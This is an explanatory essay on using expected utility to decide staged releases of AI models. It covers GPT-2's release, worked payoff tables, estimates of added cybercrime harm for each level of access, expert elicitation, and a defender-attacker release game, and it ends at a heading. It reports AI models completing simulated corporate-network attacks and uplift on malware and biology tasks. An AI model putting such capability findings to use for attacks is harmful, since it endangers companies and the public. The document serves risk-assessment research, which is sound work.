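# Expected utility and the staged release of AI models when harms cannot be put on one scale

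## What does a staged release decide, and how would expected utility decide it?

In a staged release, a developer gives people access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps and decides before each step whether to take it. A step may open the model to more users, release a larger version, or allow freer access, up to files that anyone can download and run. Developers release in steps when they expect a model to do a lot of good, fear that some users will use it for fraud or propaganda, and want to learn more about both the benefits and the harms while they can still change course.

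Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The chooser assigns a number to the value of each possible outcome (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. When a decision affects millions of people, the total has to include everyone's expected gains and losses, which is called population-level aggregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that economists and policy analysts usually treat even catastrophic risks this way, and a developer or a government could treat the release of a model the same way. Whether it should is harder to settle, because some outcomes may share no common measure, some harms may be impossible to estimate honestly, and the people who bear the risk do not all tolerate risk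 equally.

### The steps between a closed model and published weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, ranging from fully closed to fully open. Only the developer can use a fully closed model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Hosted access lets people type into a page or an app that runs on the developer's servers. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets users' own software query the model, and sometimes lets them train it further, while the developer can track who does what. Users can copy the weights of a downloadable model (the numbers it learns in training) to their own machines. For a fully open model, the developer also publishes the training data and everything else that went into the system. Solaiman lists staged release as a level too, although it is really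 a route through the others.

A release can be staged by form of access or by group of users. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers first, then an API or a test page, and the weights last, once people better understand the system's safety. Google stages its releases by group of users. By its own account, quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), it starts with internal testing, moves to trusted outside testers and then opens the model to a small share of customers.

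The levels also differ in what a developer can still do after a mistake. A company that hosts its model can revoke an account, tighten a filter or shut the service down. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's disk, where users can also disable the filters. So when a developer decides whether to take the next step, it is partly deciding which options it will have later. A stage can also end without the developer deciding to end it. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to publish the weights afterwards, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

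### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and explained why the company would not release the full model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, such as fake news stories and phishing messages. It released only a smaller version, with 124 million parameters. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other laboratories could rebuild the model, but withholding it would limit how many did so at first and allow time for a discussion.

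OpenAI then released three larger versions, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Before the May release, it considered factors including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would replicate the model, what uses OpenAI could observe or infer, and the demand for good uses. It judged the 355-million version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and thought that many others could already train something similar. Meanwhile, it shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security research.

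In August, OpenAI reported results from its partners. In one group of readers, 72% had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Detection software was accurate in the low to mid 90s, in percent, but OpenAI thought a system in actual use would probably need at least 99.9%. OpenAI wrote that the research on readers made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use could still change the plan for the last step.

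In November OpenAI completed the staged release of GPT-2 by publishing the full model's weights. In a Cornell survey, the full model's text had scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small increase over the 774-million version as a reason to go ahead. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI published the weights partly to help others work on detection and partly to give the field a test case of a completed staged release.

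These posts contain most of what an expected-utility calculation needs: a chance of misuse, a view of the benefits, and an estimate of what other people could do anyway. But none of them gives a probability of misuse or weighs misuse against the benefits in a common unit, so a reader cannot tell how bad the evidence would have had to be to stop the release. The credibility scores also point to a weakness in deciding one step at a time. The last step added 0.19 points, which looked small, but the last two steps together added 0.84. A developer who compares each version only with the one before can make a large total change through steps that each seem harmless.

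Solaiman found that developers closed or restricted their language models more often after GPT-2. By 2026, developers commonly released their strongest models to a limited group first. In April, Anthropic shared its Mythos model only with selected partners through Project Glasswing, as The Information reported. In June, OpenAI gave about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 first, at the US government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*.

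### The calculation, with invented numbers

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the justification of a release as a matter of documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead. Expected utility is one way to write such reasons down in full. Risk analysts already use half of it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Expected utility brings in the benefits too, and gives a rule for combining everything:

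expected utility of an option = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each u its utility.

Suppose a developer has a finished model and three options. The model's safeguards, the filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse, will either hold or fail. The payoffs and probabilities in the table are invented, and each payoff is a total over everyone the release affects.

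| Option (illustrative table, invented numbers) | Safeguards hold (probability 0.9) | Safeguards fail (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | +100 | −600 | 30 |
| Limited release first, then general release if no failure appears | +80 | −40 | 68 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

General release has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30, and limited release has 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 40 = 68. Limited release gives up 20 points when all goes well, because most users have to wait. But it reduces the loss from a failure from 600 to 40, because the failure appears among a few users and the developer stops. If the failure would appear only after general release, the −40 is wrong.

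Utility has no natural unit, so a figure like −600 needs explaining. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring utility with gambles. Here, the evaluator gives the probability of the safeguards holding at which she would be indifferent between general release and withholding. With the payoffs in the table, that probability is 6/7, or about 86%, because 6/7 × 100 − 1/7 × 600 = 0. If she gave 99% instead, the bad outcome would be −9,900 on her scale, and she would reject general release if the chance of failure were 10%. Multiplying every payoff by four and adding one would not change the order of the options, because only the relative distances between payoffs matter.

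Adding utilities measured this way into a population total requires a further assumption about how to compare them across people, which the table leaves unstated. Two people may rank the three options alike, and even accept exactly the same gambles among them, while a release would transform one person's life and barely matter to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that preferences alone do not reveal this difference.

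### Four axioms

The best-known justification for multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They proved that a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, or axioms, if and only if there is a utility function on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

*Completeness* requires the evaluator to judge, for every pair of options, either that one is better or that the two are equally good. Suppose one release would speed up drug research and also increase fraud against pensioners, and another would do neither. The evaluator must be able to rank these two releases or judge them equally good. Some economists define preference as whatever a person chooses, and under that definition the axiom holds automatically, since a developer always ends up doing something. But most philosophers take preference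 to be a judgment that one option is better, and a choice does not show that the chooser made that judgment. Many of them hold that a rational person may have gaps in her ranking, so long as she could fill them without contradicting herself.

*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. An evaluator who prefers API access to partner access, and partner access to withholding, must prefer API access to withholding. The usual defence is that an evaluator who breaks this rule could move from withholding to partner access, then to API access, and then pay to return to withholding. She would have lost the fee and be back where she started.

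*Continuity* means, in effect, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. If the worst result of a release is a pandemic that somebody starts with the model's help, continuity implies that at some probability of that pandemic, perhaps one in a trillion, releasing a useful model is as good as withholding it. Many people who recoil from this will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance of death for a trivial gain.

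*Independence* requires the evaluator to ignore whatever two options have in common. Suppose a developer prefers limited release to general release, then learns there is a 30% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model tomorrow, in which case both plans would have the same outcome. The news should not reverse the preference, because it affects both plans equally.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery, but a developer has to estimate the 0.9 in the table herself. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that, under a richer set of axioms, a person's preferences determine her probabilities as well as her utilities. The theory can then use her own degrees of belief, so it applies to decisions like a model release, provided those beliefs are precise enough to be worked out from her preferences.

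### Three difficulties that are easy to confuse

Some outcomes may have no common measure. Solaiman puts such a tension at the core of release decisions, between spreading power through openness and limiting harm through closedness. Suppose general release would lead to a thousand more successful frauds a year, while release only to partners would prevent these but give a handful of companies lasting power over everyone else. An evaluator may find neither result better. If the two were equally good, any small improvement would break the tie, so general release would become the better choice if it led to 999 more frauds instead of a thousand, which seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version of this argument, in which a slightly better legal career would not settle the choice between being a lawyer and being a clarinettist.

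Outcomes related in this way are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. If any outcomes are incommensurable, completeness fails, and no single figure belongs in the table. John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and others suspect that a ranking exists but we don't know it. On all of these views, the evaluator has no figure to enter now, though she might someday find one if an unknown ranking exists.

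A harm can also fit the scale and still have no defensible probability. Suppose the only danger is theft from bank accounts, so every loss is in dollars, but the model can find a kind of software flaw that no criminal has yet exploited. There is no record from which to estimate how often such attacks would succeed. Testing can fill only part of that gap. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI, when it previewed GPT-5.6, conceded that no evaluation could cover every product set-up or multi-step attack. If the evidence is consistent with both a 1% and a 20% chance of failure, the better option in the table depends on which figure is used. At 1%, general release is worth 93 and limited release 78.8. At 20%, general release is worth −40 and limited release 56.

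People also differ in risk attitude, the extra weight they give to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Suppose two officials accept every number in the table. One uses expected utility and prefers general release to withholding, 30 to 0. The other weights the 10% chance of failure as though it were 20%, gets −40 for general release, and prefers withholding to general release. (Both rank limited release first.) A 20% chance of failure also produced −40 in the bank-theft case, but this official still believes the chance is 10% and gives failure more weight. Under Lara Buchak's 2013 theory of risk-weighted expected utility, such weighting is rational. A total for a population that includes both officials has to use somebody's attitude to risk.

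The cautious official's choices can often be explained by different utilities, like those of the evaluator who held out for 99%, but utilities can't explain a pattern of choices that Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utilities for the three sums yield both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Together, the two preferences violate the independence axiom. Broome reconciles them with the theory by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as worse than just winning nothing. But if outcomes can be redescribed in this way, the theory may no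 longer rule out any choice as irrational.

More information would resolve some of these problems but not others. If the developer learned the true probability and severity of every failure, ordinary arithmetic would settle the bank-theft case. The two officials would still disagree about general release, because they already agree on the figures. They would reach agreement if the developer somehow learned in advance whether the safeguards would hold, because release would no longer be a gamble. Neither kind of information would make it easier to choose between a thousand frauds and a lasting concentration of power.

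## How is expected harm worked out for each level of access?

The −600 in the illustrative table is invented. To replace it with a real number, a developer would have to estimate, for each form of access, how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for cybercrime. The aim was to find a common scale for comparing the main AI companies' capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which each company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind states its cyber threshold in terms of expected harm, OpenAI states its own in terms of what a model can do, and Anthropic's 2026 policy has no cyber threshold.

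### The formula and its inputs

The method starts by dividing misuse into attack pathways, such as phishing or ransomware against large companies. For each pathway,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The extra harm expected from each pathway is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Adding these differences across pathways gives the total extra harm to expect if anyone can use the model through a public API. Multiplying that total by an exposure factor gives the figure for each form of access. The factor is 1 for a public API, higher for open weights and lower for restricted access.

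The baseline for the world without AI is $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated this figure by scaling up British and American surveys of victims and checking the results against spending on cyber defence. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes spending on defence but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which is treated as a lower bound. The $500 billion is split among ten pathways, ranging from amateur phishing to attacks by states on a whole country's systems, with the number of attempts, success rates and losses chosen so that the ten add up to that total.

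Their evidence on what AI adds comes mainly from a simulation called The Last Ones, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got through 16 steps on average, and no model had finished. Two models released in April did finish. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 of 10). Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 at first, and in 6 of 10 when AISI later tested a newer version. The authors use the 6 of 10 figure. By August the best result was 7 of 10, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), which tested models jointly with AISI. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights, had finished once in 10 attempts.

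These rates are weak evidence of how attacks on well-defended companies would go. As CAISI points out, the simulated network has no active defenders, the attacker faces no penalty for triggering an alarm, and the builders put in a route for the attacker to find. The rates also depend on how much computing power the tester uses, and results were still improving at the largest amount AISI tried.

### One pathway, worked through

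Take ransomware attacks on large companies. Without AI, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these would succeed, as in the simulation:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

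This pathway adds $12 billion a year to expected harm under public access. With the paper's exposure factors, it adds $24 billion if the weights are open, $6.6 billion if access is through an API with safety filters, and $108 million if only vetted customers have access.

The $12 billion depends on choices that could reasonably have been different. It covers only the new attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, they would do another $20 billion of damage. But 60% may be far too high. The authors also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, such as breaking in or moving between machines, using figures from a ransomware model in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They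 got 8.4%, about a seventh of the rate in the simulation, which would cut the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They leave the discrepancy as an open question.

### Exposure factors and results

The authors calculate each exposure factor from guesses. They multiply the share of attackers who can get access, the share of the model's ability that remains available despite its safeguards, the speed at which attackers can work and the chance that nobody detects them. They then add an allowance for leaks, such as stolen weights. Under vetted access, they assume that very few low-skilled criminals would pass the identity checks, while nearly all state hackers could pose as legitimate customers. The factor for vetted access is therefore 90 times higher for the most skilled attackers than for the least skilled.

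| Form of access | Exposure factor, from least to most skilled attackers | Added harm per year | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
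| Internal use | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these totals with a limit of $1 billion a year, taken from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. Public access is above the limit across the whole range of baselines, and internal use is below it. For vetted access to meet the limit, the checks would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it is under public access ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). The paper's own factors imply a cut to about 0.5%, which would be enough, but those factors are not based on measurements. The paper therefore treats 1.5% as a target that a company would have to prove it meets, with audited figures on how often impostors pass the identity checks, users get around the safeguards and criminals take over legitimate accounts.

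The factor of 2 for open weights is especially rough because it has to cover every modified copy of the model. People who download the model can disable its filters, retrain it and build it into other tools. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer's evaluation of the original doesn't carry over to these copies.

### How much weight the totals can bear

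Anterola and colleagues describe the pathway figures and exposure factors as their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method, and warn against using them in release decisions without independent validation. They propose extra safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones often enough to rule out a completion rate of zero. They would keep this trigger even if the dollar figures turned out to be wrong, and they say it is not a release rule.

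The result for public access holds across the whole range of baselines, but it would also hold for a less capable model. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, none of which requires a model that can take over a corporate network. For a model that never finishes The Last Ones, the total is still $49.9 billion, or 50 times the limit. By this calculation, developers should never have opened the previous generation of models to the public. Either those releases were serious mistakes, or the limit is too strict for an annual total, or the figures for low-skilled crime are too high. It would be hard to tell which from crime statistics, because an extra $67.9 billion would raise worldwide damage by about 14%, and the present level is uncertain by a factor of several.

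Two assumptions raise the total. One is that AI does nothing for defenders, although the authors think defensive AI is most mature against phishing and common malware. If it prevented half of the added harm from low-skilled attackers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it prevented all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. The other assumption is that the baseline is a world without AI. Somebody deciding whether to release one more model needs to know its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from models people already have. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and the gap has narrowed since. Some of the $67.9 billion in harm would therefore occur even if the developer withheld the model.

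Other assumptions may make the total too low. If models can run attacks on their own at machine speed, the assumed 10% rise in attempts could be a large underestimate. The assumed 1% success rate for new AI-assisted attacks on hardened organisations may also be too low. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation, with stronger security and no planted route, which two OpenAI models solved in every completed run. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). However, the simulation still had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended.

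Even so, 1% now looks low. Raising it to 60% for attacks that use unknown software flaws against hardened organisations would add only $3.7 billion to the public-access total. The change would matter more for vetted access, where expected harm would rise from $0.32 billion to $0.48 billion, because skilled attackers are the most likely to get through vetting. If attacks through software suppliers became equally successful, which AISI did not test, expected harm under vetted access would reach $0.95 billion, just under the limit.

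### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Anterola and colleagues say that a mature version of their model should replace their guesses with evidence such as estimates from structured panels of experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run such a panel. The researchers show each expert a task from a standard test of AI ability and ask, for example, how likely a criminal gang would be to build working malware with a model that could solve this task but nothing harder. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately, without having to agree. The researchers turn each revised answer into a probability distribution and draw from these distributions repeatedly, which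 gives a range of possible totals instead of a single figure.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, that asked experts about one step of one attack, the creation of malware. They told the experts that a gang without AI would succeed 25% of the time. Seven experts finished, but two had misread the question and their answers were discarded. The other five gave final estimates of 33%, 33%, 55%, 60% and 60% for a gang using a model that could solve the second-hardest task.

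The two low answers came from one discussion group and the three high ones from another. Members of the high group thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. Members of the low group replied that the tasks were tidy puzzles, while real malware work involves many messy problems at once. One member of the high group raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion. More test scores of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement, because everyone had the same scores and interpreted them differently. The researchers recommend experiments that measure how much better people do with a model's help.

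The larger study by Murray and colleagues, the source of Anterola and colleagues' phase-by-phase chances, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 experts invited gave estimates for one kind, ransomware against small firms. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack than about the chances of success, and their disagreement about the first three grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Multiplication compounds these disagreements, so if each of three factors could be three times too high, the product could be 27 times too high.

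To widen their coverage, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined each group's estimates, the humans' figure for the added risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Larger panels have addressed broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who estimated how severe 24 kinds of AI harm would be over five years, rather than how much harm one release would add.

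### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, but did not calculate a total. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record for estimating the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm per success. Experts can still give estimates, but these can't be checked against the next year's incidents, as estimates for cybercrime can.

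Tests of AI models are not enough to work out expected harm, because they mostly measure the wrong stages of an attack. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each. If one laboratory stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however much a model helps with the planning. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52%, against 22% for human experts. There is less evidence on the whole process. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' protocol scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Opus 4.6 was judged slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

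The hard stages are somewhat reassuring, but the authors think this may not last. Automated laboratories and AI design tools are making practical skill less of an obstacle, and attackers who fail at one stage may have another way through it. The authors conclude that expert estimates, with stated uncertainty, of how much AI helps at the hard stages are missing.

### Why AI research gets a speed limit instead

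The third risk in the study is that AI will automate AI research. This has never happened before and has no attack pathway of its own. It would speed up everything else, including the arrival of models that can help criminals, and leave less time to prepare. Since the authors could not trace it to particular harms, they set the threshold at a rate of progress at least five times the historical trend for at least three months.

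The figure of one year of extra progress comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI refers to progress at five times the normal rate for "several months", which the calculation takes as three. That gives four extra months of progress in each of the three months, or twelve in total. Anthropic refers to twice the normal rate for a year, which also gives twelve extra months.

The threshold was checked with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the trend of 16.4, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. The measure records how fast developers improved a model before they had that model to help them. It also doesn't separate a speed-up caused by AI from one caused by buying more computers. And a rate of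 progress has no value in dollars or lives, so it cannot go into an expected-utility calculation until somebody estimates what the faster progress would lead to.

### What the sum counts

The cyber total consists almost entirely of financial losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths, but they measure everything in dollars to keep the models consistent. Anterola and colleagues do the same. A total in dollars counts $10,000 stolen from a pensioner's savings as no worse than $10,000 stolen from a bank. It also leaves out harms that no single attack causes. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for slow, diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market. A lasting concentration of power among the few companies with access would be at least as hard to include.

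The total also leaves out the benefits of release, because Anterola and colleagues estimate only the harm in each row of a table like the illustrative one. On their central figures, moving from vetted to public access adds about $67.6 billion a year in expected harm. If people outside the vetted group would together gain more than that from using the model, and a dollar of gain counts the same as a dollar of loss, expected utility favours public access even though it is far above the limit.

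## When does expected utility favour releasing in steps?

A developer can start with vetted access and open the model to the public later. Comparing the expected harm of vetted access with that of public access leaves out this option, because it treats each as permanent. A first stage of vetted access can be worth more than the benefits it brings during that stage, because the developer may learn something that changes its next decision. Software companies, banks and other likely targets may also use the time to prepare, which helps even if the developer learns nothing.

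### Learning before a step that cannot be undone

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained in 1974 why it can be better to postpone an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher wrote about natural areas. Someone who leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but nobody can restore it once it is under water. If better estimates of the valley's worth will arrive in the meantime, comparing "dam it now" with "never dam it" leaves out the option to decide later. Keeping that option has a value, called option value, even for someone who is neutral about risk. Publishing a model's weights resembles building the dam because it is also hard to undo.

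In the illustrative table, a developer who had to choose once and for all between general release and withholding would choose general release, which has an expected utility of 30. If it could first learn, without delay or harm, whether the safeguards hold, it would release the model only when they do, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90. The information is therefore worth up to 60 points. Limited release gains 38 of those points. It loses 18 of the 90 to delay (0.9 × 20) and 4 to failures among the first users (0.1 × 40), which leaves 68.

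If failure is unlikely enough, the information is not worth the delay. Writing p for the probability of failure, general release is better when

100(1 − p) − 600p > 80(1 − p) − 40p

which means that p must be below 20/580, or about 3.4%. Above that, limited release is best until p reaches two thirds, where withholding takes over.

All this assumes that the first stage always reveals a failure. Suppose instead that it catches only a share c of failures, and that a missed failure costs the full 600 after the model is opened to everyone. With a 10% chance of failure, limited release is then worth

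0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × [40c + 600(1 − c)] = 12 + 56c

This is more than 30 only if c is above 18/56, or about 32%. The requirement changes with the probability of failure:

| Chance that the safeguards fail | Best option without a first stage | Share of failures the first stage must catch to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | General release (79) | Even 100% is not enough |
| 5% | General release (65) | 68% |
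| 10% | General release (30) | 32% |
| 14.3% | General release or withholding (both 0) | 21% |
| 20% | Withholding (0) | 50% |
| 30% | Withholding (0) | 74% |

A first stage is easiest to justify when general release and withholding look about equally good, because even modest evidence can then improve the choice. A developer who is already nearly sure which option is better needs a much more reliable test to justify a first stage.

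The evidence must also be able to change the decision. A developer who would open the model whatever the first stage revealed has in effect set c to zero. It gets 12 points instead of 30, because it incurs the loss from the delay without preventing any harm. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer would open the model regardless, as they did with OpenAI and GPT-2.

### What a small trial can miss

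Suppose the first users make 10,000 requests and nothing goes wrong. If each request had the same independent chance r of causing an incident, the chance of seeing no incidents would be (1 − r)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 in 10,000, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be that high. At that rate, a billion requests would produce about 300,000 incidents. The developer would need about three billion requests without an incident to bring the upper limit down to one per billion, which is too many for a limited trial.

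The same arithmetic shows how common a failure must be for a trial of this size to be worthwhile. The trial has a 63% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, but only a 10% chance if the failure occurs once in 100,000. To reach the 32% chance required in the table, the failure must occur about once in 26,000 uses. If it is rarer than that, the developer would do better, given these payoffs, to move straight to general release or run a larger trial.

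Attackers make the estimate worse because their requests aren't independent. Unlike an ordinary user, an attacker rewords a request until it gets past the filters, then repeats it and perhaps sells it to others, so an incident that never occurred in the trial can become routine within a day. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) points out that a persistent attacker can keep looking for remaining weaknesses. Developers therefore have to keep testing for new attacks, fix what they find, and check that later changes don't undo earlier fixes.

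Another problem is that vetting, if it works, keeps out the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to learn about. The developer can hire experts to attack the model, but they are few, and they stop when the contract ends. A clean record among trusted partners is therefore good evidence about accidents but much weaker evidence about misuse.

### A head start for defenders

A first stage that provides no information about the model can still be worthwhile if it makes later misuse less harmful. With a 10% chance of failure and no detection, limited release is worth 72 − 0.1 × L, where L is the loss from a failure after the model is opened. If that loss would be 600 under immediate general release, limited release is better only when L is below 420, so the early users would have to prevent more than 30% of the damage.

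In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) analyse such a head start as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory first commits to a release policy, and the other two respond (a Stackelberg game). Under public release, the defender and the attacker both get the new model immediately. Under a pre-release, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker gets it a set number of weeks later. Under an embargo, neither gets it, and both keep using the previous model.

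The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw in a piece of software. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch over the next nine weeks, a ninth of them each week. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each side attempts one action a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. The attacker can use a working exploit every week, and each use does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of users who have not yet installed the patch.

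The laboratory's payoff is

defender's welfare − cost of delay per week × weeks of delay

where the defender's welfare is minus the damage done and minus the cost of its own work. The researchers set the cost of delay at 0.05 units a week, and work out each side's best play backwards from the last of 48 weeks.

Giving both sides a better model does not help the defender much, because the defender has more steps to complete. The average time for a series of steps is the sum of 1 divided by each step's weekly chance of success. On the paper's estimates, if both sides have Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker has a working exploit after about 11.7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after about 13.2. With Mythos Preview, the times are 7.1 and 10.2 weeks. Both sides are faster, but the attacker's lead has doubled, from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch comes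 first, after 10.2 weeks against 11.7. (These averages leave out the attacker's second route, through the patch.)

For Mythos Preview and software with two flaws, the best policy is a pre-release of 24 weeks. Compared with public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units. Subtracting 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units for the delay leaves the laboratory's payoff 2.28 units higher.

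The chances of success behind these results are estimates from a language model. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and use each model's test scores and documentation to estimate its weekly chance of success at each step. For building an exploit, the average estimate was 14% with Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. For each of four successive model upgrades, the researchers then drew 150 sets of values from the spread of the estimates and solved the game again for each set. Early access for the defender was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview.

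This tests whether disagreement among the five personas matters, but all five are the same model, so they may share its mistakes. It would be better to replace their guesses with success rates measured in experiments. For example, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) has AI agents attack and repair the same vulnerable software, including software with flaws nobody had made public, and then checks whether new attacks get past the repairs.

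The case for any particular window length is much weaker than the case for having a window. Assuming one flaw instead of two halves the best window for Mythos Preview from 24 weeks to 12, and real software has far more than two flaws. The paper treats the 24-week figure as approximate. The value used for the cost of delay, 0.05, has no empirical basis. The researchers chose it from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, so their choice guaranteed a window in between.

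That cost is also the only term in the payoff that could include what everyone else loses by waiting, since the programmers, scientists and small businesses who could use the model do not appear in the game. If their losses raised the cost of delay above 3.48/24, or about 0.145 units a week, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. A unit is the damage that one exploit does in a week when nobody has installed a patch. Nobody can say whether 0.145 is high or low until somebody estimates both that damage and the public's losses in dollars.

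### Attackers who have other sources

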